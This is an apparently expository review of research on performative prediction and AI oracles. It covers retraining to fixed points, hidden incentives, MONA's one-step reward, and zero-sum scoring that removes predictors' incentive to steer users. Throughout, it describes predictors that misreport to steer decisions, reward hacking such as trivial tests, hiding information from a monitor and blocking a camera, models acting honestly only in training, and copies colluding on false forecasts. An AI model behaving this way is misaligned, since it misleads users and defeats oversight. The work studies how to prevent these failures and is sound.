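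Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining can fail if any one of their assumptions doesn't hold. In their simplest example, an event happens if the forecast is below one half and doesn't happen otherwise. A forecast of 1 prevents the event, so the next forecast is 0, which causes the event, and the forecasts alternate forever. The theorem's assumption about curvature rarely holds for the weights of a neural network. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the problem so that the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its weights, and again uses repeated retraining to look for a stable model.

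In the bank run example, retraining leads to a report of 10% from any starting report below 60%, and to 90% from any above it, so starting at 61% instead of 59% ruins the bank. Retraining never compares the scores of these two fixed points, so the predictor isn't steering depositors to improve its score, but this doesn't protect them.

Since the reports are honest, users can at least try to restrict the oracle to questions with one safe fixed point. Treutlein and Hudson think asking only about things the oracle can't influence would be even safer.

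Fixed points may also tend to look attractive to the people who hear them. Rubi and Johannes point out that if a forecast says an action will turn out badly for those who take it, they probably won't take it, and the forecast won't come true. But, as in a bank run, each investor may have good reason to sell on hearing that the market will fall, even if they would all be better off holding.

### Two gradients

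Developers usually train a network in small steps instead of refitting it from scratch. After each outcome, the training procedure calculates a *gradient*, the direction in which a small change would most improve the score, and moves the network slightly in that direction. To keep the mathematics simple, suppose that training adjusts the reported number directly.

The term G″(p)(f(p) − p) pushes an influential forecaster towards accuracy, and f′(p)G′(p) pushes it towards a favourable outcome. Ordinary training calculates only the first term, because the outcome is already recorded as 0 or 1 when training computes the gradient. The score depends only on the report and that recorded outcome, so the gradient doesn't account for how a different report would have changed the outcome.

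The average update over outcomes is therefore zero at the fixed points. Programmers can deliberately get the same effect with a stop-gradient, which treats the outcome's probability as a constant.

The table shows how the campaign forecast changes under three procedures, each starting from 0.5. The two gradient methods use the Brier score with its sign reversed and move the forecast by a quarter of the gradient at each step.

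| Step | Full retraining | Gradient that ignores the report's effect | Gradient that includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.560 | 0.560 |
| 2 | 0.668 | 0.602 | 0.614 |
| 5 | 0.698 | 0.666 | 0.746 |
| 10 | 0.700 | 0.694 | 0.891 |
| 20 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.000 |

The two gradient methods take the same first step because a report of 0.5 gets the same Brier score whichever outcome occurs. Their later steps differ, and one method stops at the honest report while the other continues past it to the performative optimum.

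A trained predictor's reasoning could also have either structure. Treutlein and Hudson describe a game between two parts of an oracle. One part chooses a report to match the oracle's belief, and the other adjusts the belief to match the world, given the report. If each part takes the other's choice as fixed, the only equilibria are fixed points. If the reporting part moves first and anticipates how the belief will adjust, it chooses the performative optimum. Training with a stop-gradient encourages honest reports on the training questions, but they acknowledge that the network may be optimising something else on new ones.

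### Training methods that count the report's effect

The missing term returns if the training procedure learns by trying out reports and seeing how they score. *Policy-gradient* methods, common in reinforcement learning, make a report more likely if it scored well. For the campaign, exaggerated forecasts score better on average than the honest one, so the method pushes the forecast towards 1 even without a model of how backers react. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the same happens with a learner that estimates the average score of every possible report and chooses the report with the highest estimate.

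Switching from the ordinary gradient to a policy gradient can bring back the incentive to influence the outcome even if the predictor remains episodically myopic, because that incentive doesn't depend on later questions.

The choice of benchmark matters similarly for *regret*, the amount by which a learner's total score falls short of a rival's. Treutlein and Hudson give the rival knowledge of the true probabilities but score it on the outcomes that the learner's own reports produced. Under mild conditions, average regret then shrinks to zero exactly when the average score lost to inaccurate reports does. Reporting 0.7 for the campaign gives no regret, and reporting 1 gives about 0.065 per question. If the rival is instead scored on the outcomes its own reports would have caused, the honest report of 0.7 gives a regret of 0.06 and reporting 1 gives none. In Treutlein and Hudson's model of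 a prediction market, prices end up close to fixed points if each trader is small.

### Incentives that an outer loop brings out

An outer layer of training can also undo myopia. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this on learners that were myopic by design. They call an incentive *hidden* if some behaviour would improve performance but the learner wouldn't learn it more often than chance, however much capacity and training it had. They built two simple tests in which a learner can do better later by doing worse now, and it fails if it does so.

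In the first test, a forecasting task, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step, both with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction for each is zero. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops being random at the next step and is easy to predict. A prediction just above 0.5 adds slightly more than 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step but lowers the error at the next. A far-sighted oracle makes the same kind of trade-off when it misreports to get easier questions.

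In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round and one that always defects earns −0.5, but an agent that cares only about the present reward should defect, so defecting counts as passing the test.

Ordinary learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. They did not change the loss or the rewards, but the learners often failed when populations were large and intervals were short.

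The failures occur partly because selection over several steps favours learners whose earlier sacrifices have since raised their rewards. But failures also occurred when the interval was a single step, so that the outer loop's horizon was no longer than the learners' own. The paper suggests that selection also responds to a correlation, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, and so tends to have a higher present reward. In a worked example with five cooperating agents, one switches to defection and gets a reward of 0.5, so selection copies it. In the next round it plays against its own earlier defection and gets −0.5, so selection replaces it, which makes it hard for defection to take over.

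Two control experiments separated these mechanisms. When the outer loop used reinforcement learning to maximise the total reward over an interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. To test the correlation alone, the researchers used Q-learning, which estimates each action's average reward, with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. The researchers had started the agent with an invented memory of defecting after a defection and with its previous move set to cooperation. Without that kind of start, the agent always learned to defect. The correlation can therefore produce the failure by itself, but this experiment gives little idea of how often it would.

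The proposed remedy is *context swapping*, which rotates learners through copies of the environment. A learner that makes the next step easier has moved to another copy by then, so a different learner benefits. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners in both tests. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

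Context swapping didn't work in a more complicated simulation, where a small network predicted which type of news article a user would click. Showing an article increased the user's interest in its topic, and the appeal of the top article affected how likely users were to return. In 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests faster and further and the mix of users faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%, and less when accuracy was lower, so only fairly strong predictors seem to have exploited their influence on users.

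These are toy environments from 2020, and the researchers deliberately gave the learners a way to influence later data. A network that learns only from a fixed archive cannot do this during training. But if a company runs several forecasting systems, keeps the one with the best record over a year, and builds its next system from that one, this selection acts as an outer loop. It could favour a forecaster that made its own later questions easier, even if every individual update was myopic.

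### Policies that past data can't tell apart

None of these learners understood its situation. Rubi and Johannes consider a more capable oracle that learns from historical records. The recorded events have already happened, so no report in training can change an outcome or a later question. Many policies report true probabilities when they have no influence. All of them get the lowest possible expected loss in training, and their differences appear only after people start reading the reports.

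| What the predictor pursues | What it does once people read its reports |
|---|---|
| Reporting the probability it believes | Looks for a fixed point, with no preference among them |
| The best expected score on the present question | Gives the performatively optimal report |
| The best score on the present question in hindsight | Also uses any later opportunity to make the forecast come true |
| The best total score over all questions | Misreports today if this makes later questions easier |
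| The present score, treating its choice as evidence about its other answers | May trade favours with its own earlier and later answers |
| The probability in a world where nobody reads the report | Gives the counterfactual oracle's answer |

Rubi and Johannes give one reason to expect the first policy. A predictor that maximises its score has to estimate the probabilities and then calculate which report would score best. On historical data, the best report is always the estimate itself, so if training favours simple policies, it should produce a predictor that skips the second step.

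This argument seems fairly strong for a network that only forecasts. It is weaker for a system that has learned to plan for other purposes, because it already has the mechanisms needed for the extra calculation and could easily apply them to its reports.

They also think many training procedures may produce myopia by default, as long as predictions don't affect later questions during training, but they say current methods can neither guarantee myopia nor check for it. Defining the present as a short period instead of a single question doesn't help much. If the oracle's score counts forecasts that are still open, it can immediately use a new answer to improve their prospects. If the score counts only resolved forecasts, the oracle has reason to predict well only about the very near future.

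Even a predictor that cares only about the present question can act as if it were far-sighted, depending on how it reasons about its choices. In the earlier example where each misreport makes the next question easier, a predictor might reason that if it misreports now, it probably also misreported last time, which would have made the present question easier. It would then expect a higher score from misreporting, even if only the present score counts. The Q-learning agents showed a crude version of the same pattern without any reasoning, because their cooperative moves usually followed other cooperative moves.

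Historical data can't reveal whether a predictor tends to choose answers that make its other answers easier, because no answer has that effect in such data. Rubi and Johannes hope that training will produce predictors that consider only what their reports cause, but they note that a capable predictor that doesn't do this would look exactly the same in training. They think the danger is greatest when an oracle expects further questions before the current one resolves.

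### Would gradient descent remove the far-sighted predictor?

People who expect training to produce myopia often argue from how gradients work. Suppose part of a network starts to distort today's report to make tomorrow's question easier. This raises today's error, so the gradient update weakens that part. The smaller error tomorrow does not strengthen it, because the gradient is computed with tomorrow's question held fixed. The economist in Demski's parable makes a similar argument, and the ordinary learners in the forecasting test behaved consistently with it.

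The opposing argument is that a non-myopic predictor may never make a mistake in training that the gradient could correct. While it is weak, it lacks the ability to influence anything. Later, it may be able to recognise that it is working through an archive, where influence is impossible, and so report accurately until it has a chance to influence outcomes. Its training loss is then the same as an honest predictor's. On this view, training also gives networks general skills because those skills improve accuracy. A network that already selects which evidence to examine and how long to process it may come to use influence over the world as another way to be accurate.

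Defenders of gradient descent have two replies. The first is that a network that learned to manipulate only after training would have to pass through a stage in which it recognised training imperfectly. It would sometimes distort a report during training, when this would achieve nothing, and the gradient would push against the habit before it was fully formed. The second is that we need more reason to expect such a network than the fact that it would behave like an honest predictor in training. A network that forecasts well in training and outputs a picture of a paperclip afterwards would also have a perfect training record, but nobody expects training to produce one.

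The first reply depends on how often the mistakes happen. If a network misclassifies one training question in a thousand as real use, and misreports by 0.2 each time, its average Brier loss rises by 0.00004. That difference might be too small for training to distinguish from noise, especially if the planning ability behind the mistakes improves accuracy elsewhere. The second reply again rests on claims about which policies networks learn most readily, where the simplicity argument supports honest reporting and the argument from general skills supports planning. No experiment has settled the question for a capable forecaster.

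The two sides also often describe different kinds of training. When a system trains on live questions with ordinary gradients, distorted reports are scored as errors. There is then a strong case that training removes the tendency to distort, unless an outer loop rewards the later gains from distortion. A system trained only on an archive, however, may produce no distorted reports to penalise.

### Confining reward to a single step

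More recently, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested one-step reward on language models to try to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through a sequence of actions that its designers wouldn't want. The method reinforces each action using only the reward for that step. To keep the agent useful on long tasks, the reward includes an overseer's judgment of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what the action leads to.

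The paper proves that, when choosing an action, such an agent has an incentive to control the present state, reward and approval but not any later state or reward. An agent under ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control all of them.

In one of the paper's three test environments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes tests for a programming task and then writes code that has to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward rose, but its code did poorly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The agent trained with one-step reward earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

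In the other two environments, ordinary training taught a model reviewing loan applications to hide an applicant's nationality in its notes so that a monitor would miss it, and taught an agent in a simple grid world to block a camera so that it could score twice. The one-step method prevented both behaviors without extra information or any ability to detect the cheating, even when the overseer's judgments were noisy.

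If each question counts as one step, the theorem describes episodic myopia, and the experiments are evidence that one-step reward can preserve it during training. However, the language-model tasks had only two steps, and none of the three environments involved probability forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the method does not prevent single-step hacks, such as a chatbot telling users what they want to hear. Announcing that a bank run is certain, and thereby making one likely, is also a single action with a high reward.

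Proper scoring also conflicts with the rule against rewarding observed consequences, because a forecast's score depends on the outcome, and the outcome is partly a consequence of the forecast once people act on it. The paper reports that multi-step hacking can return even with one-step training if the overseer's approval depends on outcomes. A designer could ask the overseer to judge each forecast before the event, but people consult an oracle because its forecasts are better than their own.

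Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that although their method stops reinforcement learning from encouraging multi-step hacks, the finished model might pursue them anyway if other parts of its training have given it a character of its own. Similarly, when developers train a language model to forecast, confining the score to one question doesn't remove aims the model may have acquired in earlier training.

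## Forecasts that guide a decision

A forecast usually changes an outcome because somebody reacts to it. When a single user is choosing between known options, the oracle can forecast what would follow from each one, such as the chance that a product will succeed if the company launches it this year and the chance if it waits. These *conditional forecasts* influence which date the company chooses, and nobody can ever score the forecast for the other date. An ordinary proper scoring rule can therefore still fail, even though the forecasts seem to have nothing left to influence once the company has chosen.

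### When conditioning gives a question an answer

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Philip Boeken, Onno Zoeter and Joris Mooij work out when a correct conditional forecast exists. In one of their examples, a government orders social distancing against Covid-19 whenever the forecast chance of a large wave is above 50%. Distancing prevents the wave, which is otherwise certain. There is no wave after a forecast above 50%, and there is one after any other forecast, so no single forecast of the wave's probability can be right. But a pair of conditional forecasts, 100% without distancing and 0% with it, is right whatever the government does after reading it.

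It works because the government's decision *separates* the forecast from the outcome, meaning that every causal route from the forecast to the outcome runs through the decision, and no hidden factor influences both the decision and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that if a designer knows only which variables influence which, separation is necessary and sufficient to guarantee a correct forecast. If any route bypasses the decision, some world with the same pattern of influences has no correct forecast. For example, people who read an alarming forecast might stay at home before any order. The chance of a wave without an order would then depend on the forecast again, and the forecaster would have to condition on the public's behaviour too.

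Separation also makes retraining easier. The crowdfunding forecast approached its fixed point only gradually. When the decision separates forecast from outcome, the results under each option don't depend on what the previous model reported. A single round of retraining therefore reaches the correct conditional forecasts if every option has some chance of occurring, there is enough data, and the model is flexible enough.

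Conditioning is not useful for a bank run because the forecast acts through depositors' withdrawals, and those withdrawals are the run. A forecast that a run will occur if most depositors withdraw their money would be correct but uninformative. Conditioning is better suited to cases when the forecast affects the outcome through the user's own identifiable decision. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that, even then, separation may be hard to justify in practice.

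### The forecast that nobody tests

Suppose option A succeeds with probability 0.5 and option B with probability 0.1. The user takes the option with the higher forecast. The predictor has access to both probabilities and minimizes its expected Brier loss on this one question.

| Report for A | Report for B | Option taken | Expected Brier loss | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | A | 0.25 | 50% |
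| 0.05 | 0.1 | B | 0.09 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | B | 0.258 | 10% |

If the predictor is honest, the user chooses A, which is a coin toss and so as hard to predict as a yes-or-no question can be. If the predictor understates A, the user chooses B, whose likely failure is much easier to predict. The loss falls from 0.25 to 0.09, and the lie about A is never scored because nobody tries A. Anyone checking the predictor's record finds only an accurate forecast for B. Overstating B doesn't reduce the loss here, because the user then tries B and the false forecast is scored.

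Episodic myopia doesn't help, because the predictor gains on the current question. The proof that the scoring rule is proper still holds for each forecast separately, but the predictor can choose which forecast the user will test.

The example adapts one from *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) that used the logarithmic score and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. Othman and Sandholm also proved that, with a single predictor and a user who always takes the option that looks best, no *symmetric* scoring rule can ensure both that honesty is optimal and that the user gets the best option. Symmetric rules treat all outcomes alike, so the designer doesn't have to specify which outcomes are good. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both symmetric.

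*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a case with higher stakes. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the unit asks for a single forecast, no forecast can be right, and the one with the best expected score is exactly 70%. With that forecast, the patient gets no extra care and the expected Brier loss is 0.13. With a forecast just above 70%, the patient would get extra care, but the expected loss would be about 0.41.

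Asking for conditional forecasts doesn't ensure that the patients get the care they need. The predictor can report a 90% risk without extra care and a higher risk with it, which makes the care look harmful. If the patients then don't receive it, the predictor's expected loss is 0.09, compared with 0.16 if it reports the true risks and they do receive it.

In both examples, the forecast for the option taken is accurate. Boeken and colleagues show that this forecast can also be false if the user chooses by a less straightforward rule. In their example, option 0 succeeds with probability 0.5 and option 1 with probability 0.25. The user takes option 1 only if the forecast for option 0 is at most 0.4 and the forecast for option 1 is at least 0.4. Honest forecasts lead to option 0 and a loss of 0.25. If the predictor reports 0.4 for both, the user takes option 1, and the loss is 0.21. Both forecasts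 are then false, including the one that the user tests. Adding some random choice doesn't necessarily help. If the user picks an option by coin toss a third of the time, lying still gives a loss of about 0.22, compared with 0.24 for honesty.

Their impossibility theorem generalises this example to any ordinary scoring rule, such as the Brier or logarithmic score, under which a slightly wrong forecast of an easy question can score better than a perfect forecast of a hard one. For every such rule, there is a way of choosing between options that lets a forecaster improve its expected score by giving a false forecast for the option taken, even though the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision.

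The proof constructs a user who takes the easy option only after hearing one particular lie. The theorem shows that a designer who knows nothing about how the user chooses can't guarantee honesty by picking a better ordinary scoring formula. Few real users behave like the one in the proof, so the theorem doesn't show that misreporting the tested option is common.

### Remedies with one predictor

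One remedy is to test every forecast some of the time. In *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011), Chen, Kash and colleagues have the user choose at random, with known probabilities that are never zero, and divide the score by the probability of the option taken. Suppose the user takes the option with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. When the user takes the less promising option, the loss is multiplied by twenty, which offsets how rarely that option is chosen. The predictor's expected loss is therefore the sum of its ordinary expected losses on A and B, regardless of which option its forecasts favor. Honest forecasts give an expected loss of 0.34. Reporting 0.05 for A adds 0.45², or about 0.2, and the predictor no longer benefits from steering the user to B.

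However, the user has to be willing to take every option, including any catastrophic ones. Hudson doubts that people could commit to this, and notes that they may not know their own probabilities exactly. Making the bad options extremely unlikely doesn't solve the problem for a trained network. If the user takes an option once in a million decisions, the network needs millions of decisions to learn anything from it.

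Oesterheld and Conitzer keep the user's choice deterministic and give the predictor a stake in the result. For example, the predictor could buy shares that pay out if the chosen option succeeds. A full set of shares pays 1 in total, and the price rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the predictor buys. If the user takes A, the predictor buys until the price reaches 0.5, which reveals its belief that A has a 0.5 chance of success, and its expected profit is 0.125. If the user takes B, its expected profit is only 0.005, so it has an incentive to get the user to take A.

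For a yes-or-no result, the profit from this scheme is half the difference between a bonus of 1, paid only for success, and the Brier loss. The bonus outweighs the incentive to favor an option just because its result is easy to predict. Every proper rule has an underlying curve that gives the expected score of an honest forecast at each probability. For the Brier score, this curve is a bowl that is equally high at 0 and 1, and the bonus tilts it so that it rises all the way from 0 to 1.

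Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that when there are more than two outcomes, such a rule can strictly reward only the best recommendation and an honest estimate of its expected payoff. If it also rewarded the predictor for accurately predicting the distribution of outcomes, the predictor would favour options whose distribution was easy to predict. A user who also wants to know the chance of a disaster therefore has no guarantee of an honest answer about it.

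The scheme also needs someone to measure how good the result was. Hudson objects that people find it hard to specify what they value, and that some outcomes might change their values or their ability to report them. Relying on this measurement is also a serious drawback for an oracle, because a system rewarded according to its user's recorded payoff has a goal in the world, which many designers hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

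#### Adding a small reward for accuracy

The first of Boeken and colleagues' two solutions scales the user's payoff and the forecast's accuracy from 0 to 1. The predictor's score is the payoff plus Δ times an ordinary proper score, where Δ is smaller than the difference in expected payoff between any two options. Because the accuracy score can vary by at most 1, the predictor can gain at most Δ by steering the user to an option whose outcome is easier to forecast, which is less than it would lose from the lower expected payoff. It therefore steers the user to the best option and then has a strict incentive to forecast that option's outcome honestly. This goes beyond Oesterheld and Conitzer's limit, but only because the designer knows a minimum gap between the options' expected payoffs in advance.

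Suppose one option has ten equally likely outcomes with an average payoff of 0.50, and another has a certain payoff of 0.45. On a quadratic score scaled from 0 to 1, an honest forecaster earns 0.55 for accuracy on the first and 1 on the second. If the accuracy score had full weight, the totals would be 1.05 and 1.45, and the predictor would favour the worse option. With a weight of Δ = 0.04, the totals are 0.522 and 0.49, so it favours the better one. But this weight also makes the penalty for any false forecast 25 times smaller. When the options' average payoffs are close, the designer can only offer a weak incentive for accuracy.

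#### Removing the reward for easy questions

The second solution addresses the cause of the problem more directly. The expected Brier loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability q, plus q(1 − q), which reflects how hard the question is. A predictor that can choose its question can lower its expected loss by choosing one with a smaller q(1 − q). If the user could subtract that term from the loss, only the forecast's error would remain.

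The user doesn't know *q*, but can estimate the second part from repeated results. Boeken and colleagues give a formula that is correct on average as long as there are at least two independent results under the option it grades. With exactly two, it reduces to a simple product:

penalty = (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p)

Each *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Because the results are independent, the expected penalty is (q − p)², with no term for how hard the result is to predict. In the two-option example, an honest forecast for either option has an expected penalty of zero if the user takes that option, so the predictor no longer gains by steering the user to B.

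A predictor that understates A and tells the truth about B also has an expected penalty of zero, so it loses nothing by understating A. This solution guarantees an honest forecast for the chosen option, but not that the user chooses the best option. If the user gives every option some chance of being chosen, the predictor's only optimal policy is to be honest about all of them. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' scheme, the user doesn't need to know those chances.

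The same penalty would work for unconditional forecasts. In the bank example, all three fixed points would have an expected penalty of zero, so a predictor would have no reason to prefer an honest forecast of 90% to one of 10%, or to raise a false alarm at 100%. But a bank can't have two independent runs after the same forecast. The method suits recurring decisions, such as treating many similar patients, but not the one-off questions for which people might most want an oracle.

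### Two predictors scored against each other

Hudson removes the reward for easy questions by adding a second predictor. Both predictors forecast the result of every option, and the user chooses one option. Each predictor then receives its own score on that option minus the other predictor's score. The game is *zero-sum*, because whatever one predictor gains, the other loses.

With the Brier score, let the predictors report p₁ and p₂ for the option taken, whose true probability of success is *q*. The first predictor's expected score is its rival's loss minus its own:

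[(p₂ − q)² + q(1 − q)] − [(p₁ − q)² + q(1 − q)] = (p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²

The difficulty of the question affects both predictors' losses equally and cancels out, so neither predictor benefits from steering the user towards an easy question. This method needs only one result, whereas Boeken and colleagues' estimate needs at least two.

The scoring rule isn't enough by itself, because both predictors could understate A and score zero each. Hudson prevents this with a rule for how the user handles disagreement. The user considers only the most favourable forecast for each option and chooses the option for which that forecast is highest. Hudson calls this an *optimistic* rule in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), the preprint of the same paper.

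The table shows what happens in the two-option example when both predictors report 0.1 for B but may differ about A.

| First predictor on A | Second predictor on A | Option taken | First predictor's expected score | Second predictor's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | A | −0.2025 | 0.2025 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | B | 0 | 0 |

If only one predictor understates A, the user believes the other and takes A, which exposes the lie. If both understate it, either can gain 0.2025 by telling the truth. Both understating A is therefore not an *equilibrium*, meaning a set of reports in which no predictor can gain by changing only its own.

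Exaggeration fails for a similar reason. Suppose both predictors report 0.7 for B, so the user takes B. If one switches to 0.1, the user still takes B because the other's 0.7 is still the best forecast for it, and the honest predictor gains 0.36.

### What the theorem guarantees

Hudson's main theorem generalises this reasoning to any number of options and outcomes, and to two or more predictors. Each predictor receives its own score minus the average of the others' scores, and the underlying score must be symmetric and strictly proper. The user must be able to rank all possible forecasts consistently and follow the optimistic rule. The theorem also assumes that each predictor knows the true probabilities and maximises its expected score while treating the others' reports as fixed.

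Under these conditions, it is an equilibrium for every predictor to be honest. There may be other equilibria, but in all of them the user takes the best option and every forecast for that option is true. The proof starts from the fact that an honest predictor's expected score is never negative, because no rival can do better than the truth on whichever option the user takes. Since the scores sum to zero, every predictor's expected score in equilibrium must be exactly zero. Hudson then shows that if the predictors misled the user about the best option, at least one of them could get a positive expected score, so misleading the user can't be an equilibrium.

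The guarantee is weaker for options the user doesn't take. Lying about one of these options doesn't affect a predictor's score unless the lie is large enough for a rival to exploit. Suppose B's true chance of success is 0.4 instead of 0.1, and the first predictor reports 0.1 for it. The second can report 0.51, which makes the user take B. The second's squared error is then about 0.012 and the first's is 0.09, so the second gains. In equilibrium, neither predictor can report less than 0.3 for B.

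When B's true chance is 0.1, as in the original example, the second predictor would have to exaggerate too much to get the user to take B, so this threat does not rule out any forecast for B from 0 to 0.5. The rule therefore keeps forecasts more accurate for close competitors than for clearly worse options. This is probably the better priority for making a choice, but it makes the forecasts a poor guide for a user who wants to know exactly how bad a rejected option would have been.

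Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only this form of zero-sum scoring can give the guarantee for every consistent ranking the user might have. The theorem allows one variation, which is to add to a predictor's score a term that depends only on the other predictors' reports. It doesn't cover rewarding the predictor based on the user's payoff, because that rule isn't symmetric.

Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident and that designers have to build them in. This is fair for predictors that maximise their scores. It applies less to networks trained with ordinary gradients, which don't reward steering, although Hudson notes that selection between models or a move from historical data to real decisions could still produce steering.

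### Other ways to choose

An optimistic user considers only the most favourable forecast for each option, which may be hard to accept when the predictors disagree. Hudson shows that averaging the forecasts also works, but only for two predictors and a user who ranks options by something like expected payoff.

With more predictors, averaging can leave them all giving the same false forecast because none can gain by correcting it alone. Suppose A's true chance is 0.5 and B's is 0.4, and ten predictors all report 0 for A and 0.4 for B. The user takes B. A single predictor that changes its report can raise the average for A to 0.1 at most and lower the average for B only to 0.36. It can't get the user to take A, so it gains nothing by reporting the truth. A large enough group of predictors could change the user's choice and gain from it, and the preprint proves that averaging works if groups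 can coordinate in this way. Alternatively, the user can pick one predictor at random and take the option it rates highest. A lone honest predictor then has a one-in-ten chance of having its forecast for A tested, which is enough for it to gain by being honest.

Random choice can also produce honest forecasts for options other than the best one. The user needs to randomise only over options they would be willing to take if they knew the true probabilities. Under mild conditions on how the user randomises, forecasts for all of these options are honest in every equilibrium. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' scheme, the user never has to risk taking a catastrophic option.

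Under another rule, the user always takes an option that the predictors disagree about, if there is one. In theory, this makes honesty about every option the only equilibrium. Hudson acknowledges that in practice any small difference between the forecasts would leave the user choosing more or less at random.

### Searching through many options

Conditional forecasts protect the user only if the options are detailed enough. In Hudson's example, someone going out for lunch asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant, but not for each dish. The predictor can still influence what the person orders, perhaps by predicting that they won't enjoy their meal, which leads them to choose something cheap. Describing the options in more detail prevents this but makes the list much longer.

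The user can search a long list by repeatedly halving it. In each round, the predictors forecast what will happen if the final choice comes from the first half and what will happen if it comes from the second. The user keeps the half with the better forecast and repeats. A thousand options need only ten rounds. For lunch, the rounds might settle the cuisine, then the restaurant and then the dish.

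In principle, one comparison is enough. The user first asks a predictor which option they will choose, and scores the answer with an ordinary scoring rule. The competing predictors then compare that option with the set of all the others.

Searching by halves works even though the forecasts in one round determine which questions come next. A far-sighted predictor with an ordinary score would have reason to steer the search towards easy questions. Under zero-sum scoring, its expected score in each later round is zero whether the questions are easy or hard, so it has no motive to lie in one round to get easier questions later, or to attract or discourage further questions. Zero-sum scoring reduces the need for episodic myopia, as long as the predictors care only about their scores and neither expects to know more than the other about any later question. The extra term that the uniqueness theorem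 permits must also be zero, since otherwise some questions could be worth more than others.

### The toy experiments

Hudson tested zero-sum training in a simulated world with eight options, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated user had randomly generated preferences. The user was more likely to take options whose forecasts it preferred, but could take any option. This makes the test easier than the case in the main theorem, where the user always takes the option that looks best.

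Hudson created an incentive to steer by letting the gradient run through the forecasts' effect on the user's choice. One group of networks trained this way on the logarithmic score with no remedy. Networks in a second group competed against frozen copies of themselves that made identical forecasts. In a third group, each network competed against itself using *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network, so that the two forecasts differed slightly.

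The paper plots its results without listing final values. Without a remedy, the networks had the best scores on the options the user took, because they steered the user to predictable ones. Their accuracy across all the options rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's payoff levelled off early. Under both kinds of zero-sum training, accuracy and payoff continued to rise. Steering also reinforced itself, because the worse a network's forecast for an option was, the more the gradient pushed it to steer the user away from that option, and so the less it learned about it.

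A second experiment began with networks that had already learned to steer the user's choice. Competition against an identical frozen copy removed the steering at about the same rate as blocking the gradient through that choice. The mathematics predicts this, because the scores of two identical forecasts cancel out under every option, so the gradient rewards only accuracy. Training with dropout reduced steering faster and further than blocking the gradient did, and that difference was statistically significant, but the difference between the two zero-sum methods was not significant. Hudson suggests that when the forecasts for an option differ slightly, the more accurate one gains if the user takes that option, which helps the network unlearn steering.

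The results changed little when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasts, added more predictors or first trained the networks on historical data. The experiments show that zero-sum training removes a known incentive from small networks. A designer who can block the gradient gets much of the same benefit without a second predictor, so the method would matter most for systems that learn to steer by some means other than that gradient. The experiments didn't include any such systems.

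### Rivals that know different things, and rivals that think alike

The main theorem assumes that every predictor's beliefs match the true probabilities. Suppose two predictors both correctly believe that action A has a 0.5 chance of success, but only the first correctly believes that B's chance is 0.4, while the second believes it is 0.1. If both report their beliefs, the user takes A and each predictor scores zero. If the first instead reports 0.51 for B, the user takes B, and the first predictor gains about 0.078 because 0.51 is closer than 0.1 to the true probability. The user's chance of success falls from 50% to 40% because the first predictor can score higher on a question that its rival is less informed about.

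A more careful second predictor might anticipate this. If the user takes B only when the first predictor knows something in B's favour, the correct forecast for B *given that the user takes it* is higher than 0.1. By reporting 0.4, the second predictor could remove the first predictor's gain, but its forecast would then describe only the cases in which the user takes B. Hudson's theorem doesn't establish whether such reasoning leads back to honesty, and Hudson lists unequal knowledge among the unsolved problems.

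Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a way to divide the work between two experts whose knowledge may differ somewhat. The first expert recommends an option and receives a share of the payoff. The user always follows the recommendation, and the second expert receives a Brier score for forecasting its result. The second expert can be honest because it has no influence on the choice. However, somebody must again measure the payoff, and the arrangement works only when the first expert already knows which option is best.

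Hudson considers unequal knowledge less worrying when both predictors are copies of one network, as in the experiments. But using copies makes collusion a greater concern. If both predictors report 0.05 for A, each scores zero, the same as if both were honest. Predictors that only maximize their scores have no reason to agree on this false report, because no agreement can raise both scores. With more than two predictors, a group also can't gain at the expense of an honest outsider, whose expected score is never negative. But if the predictors share some other interest in the user taking B, they can make the false report without lowering their scores, as long as neither breaks the agreement to gain 0.2025.

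Copies might not need an agreement, because a predictor might reason, like the counterfactual oracles that hid helpful designs in their answers, that its copy will report whatever it reports. It would then expect a score of zero for every report, so the scoring rule would give it no incentive to be accurate. The theorem avoids this by assuming that each predictor treats the other's report as fixed. That assumption is more plausible for two systems with different designs and training, but such systems are also more likely to know different things.

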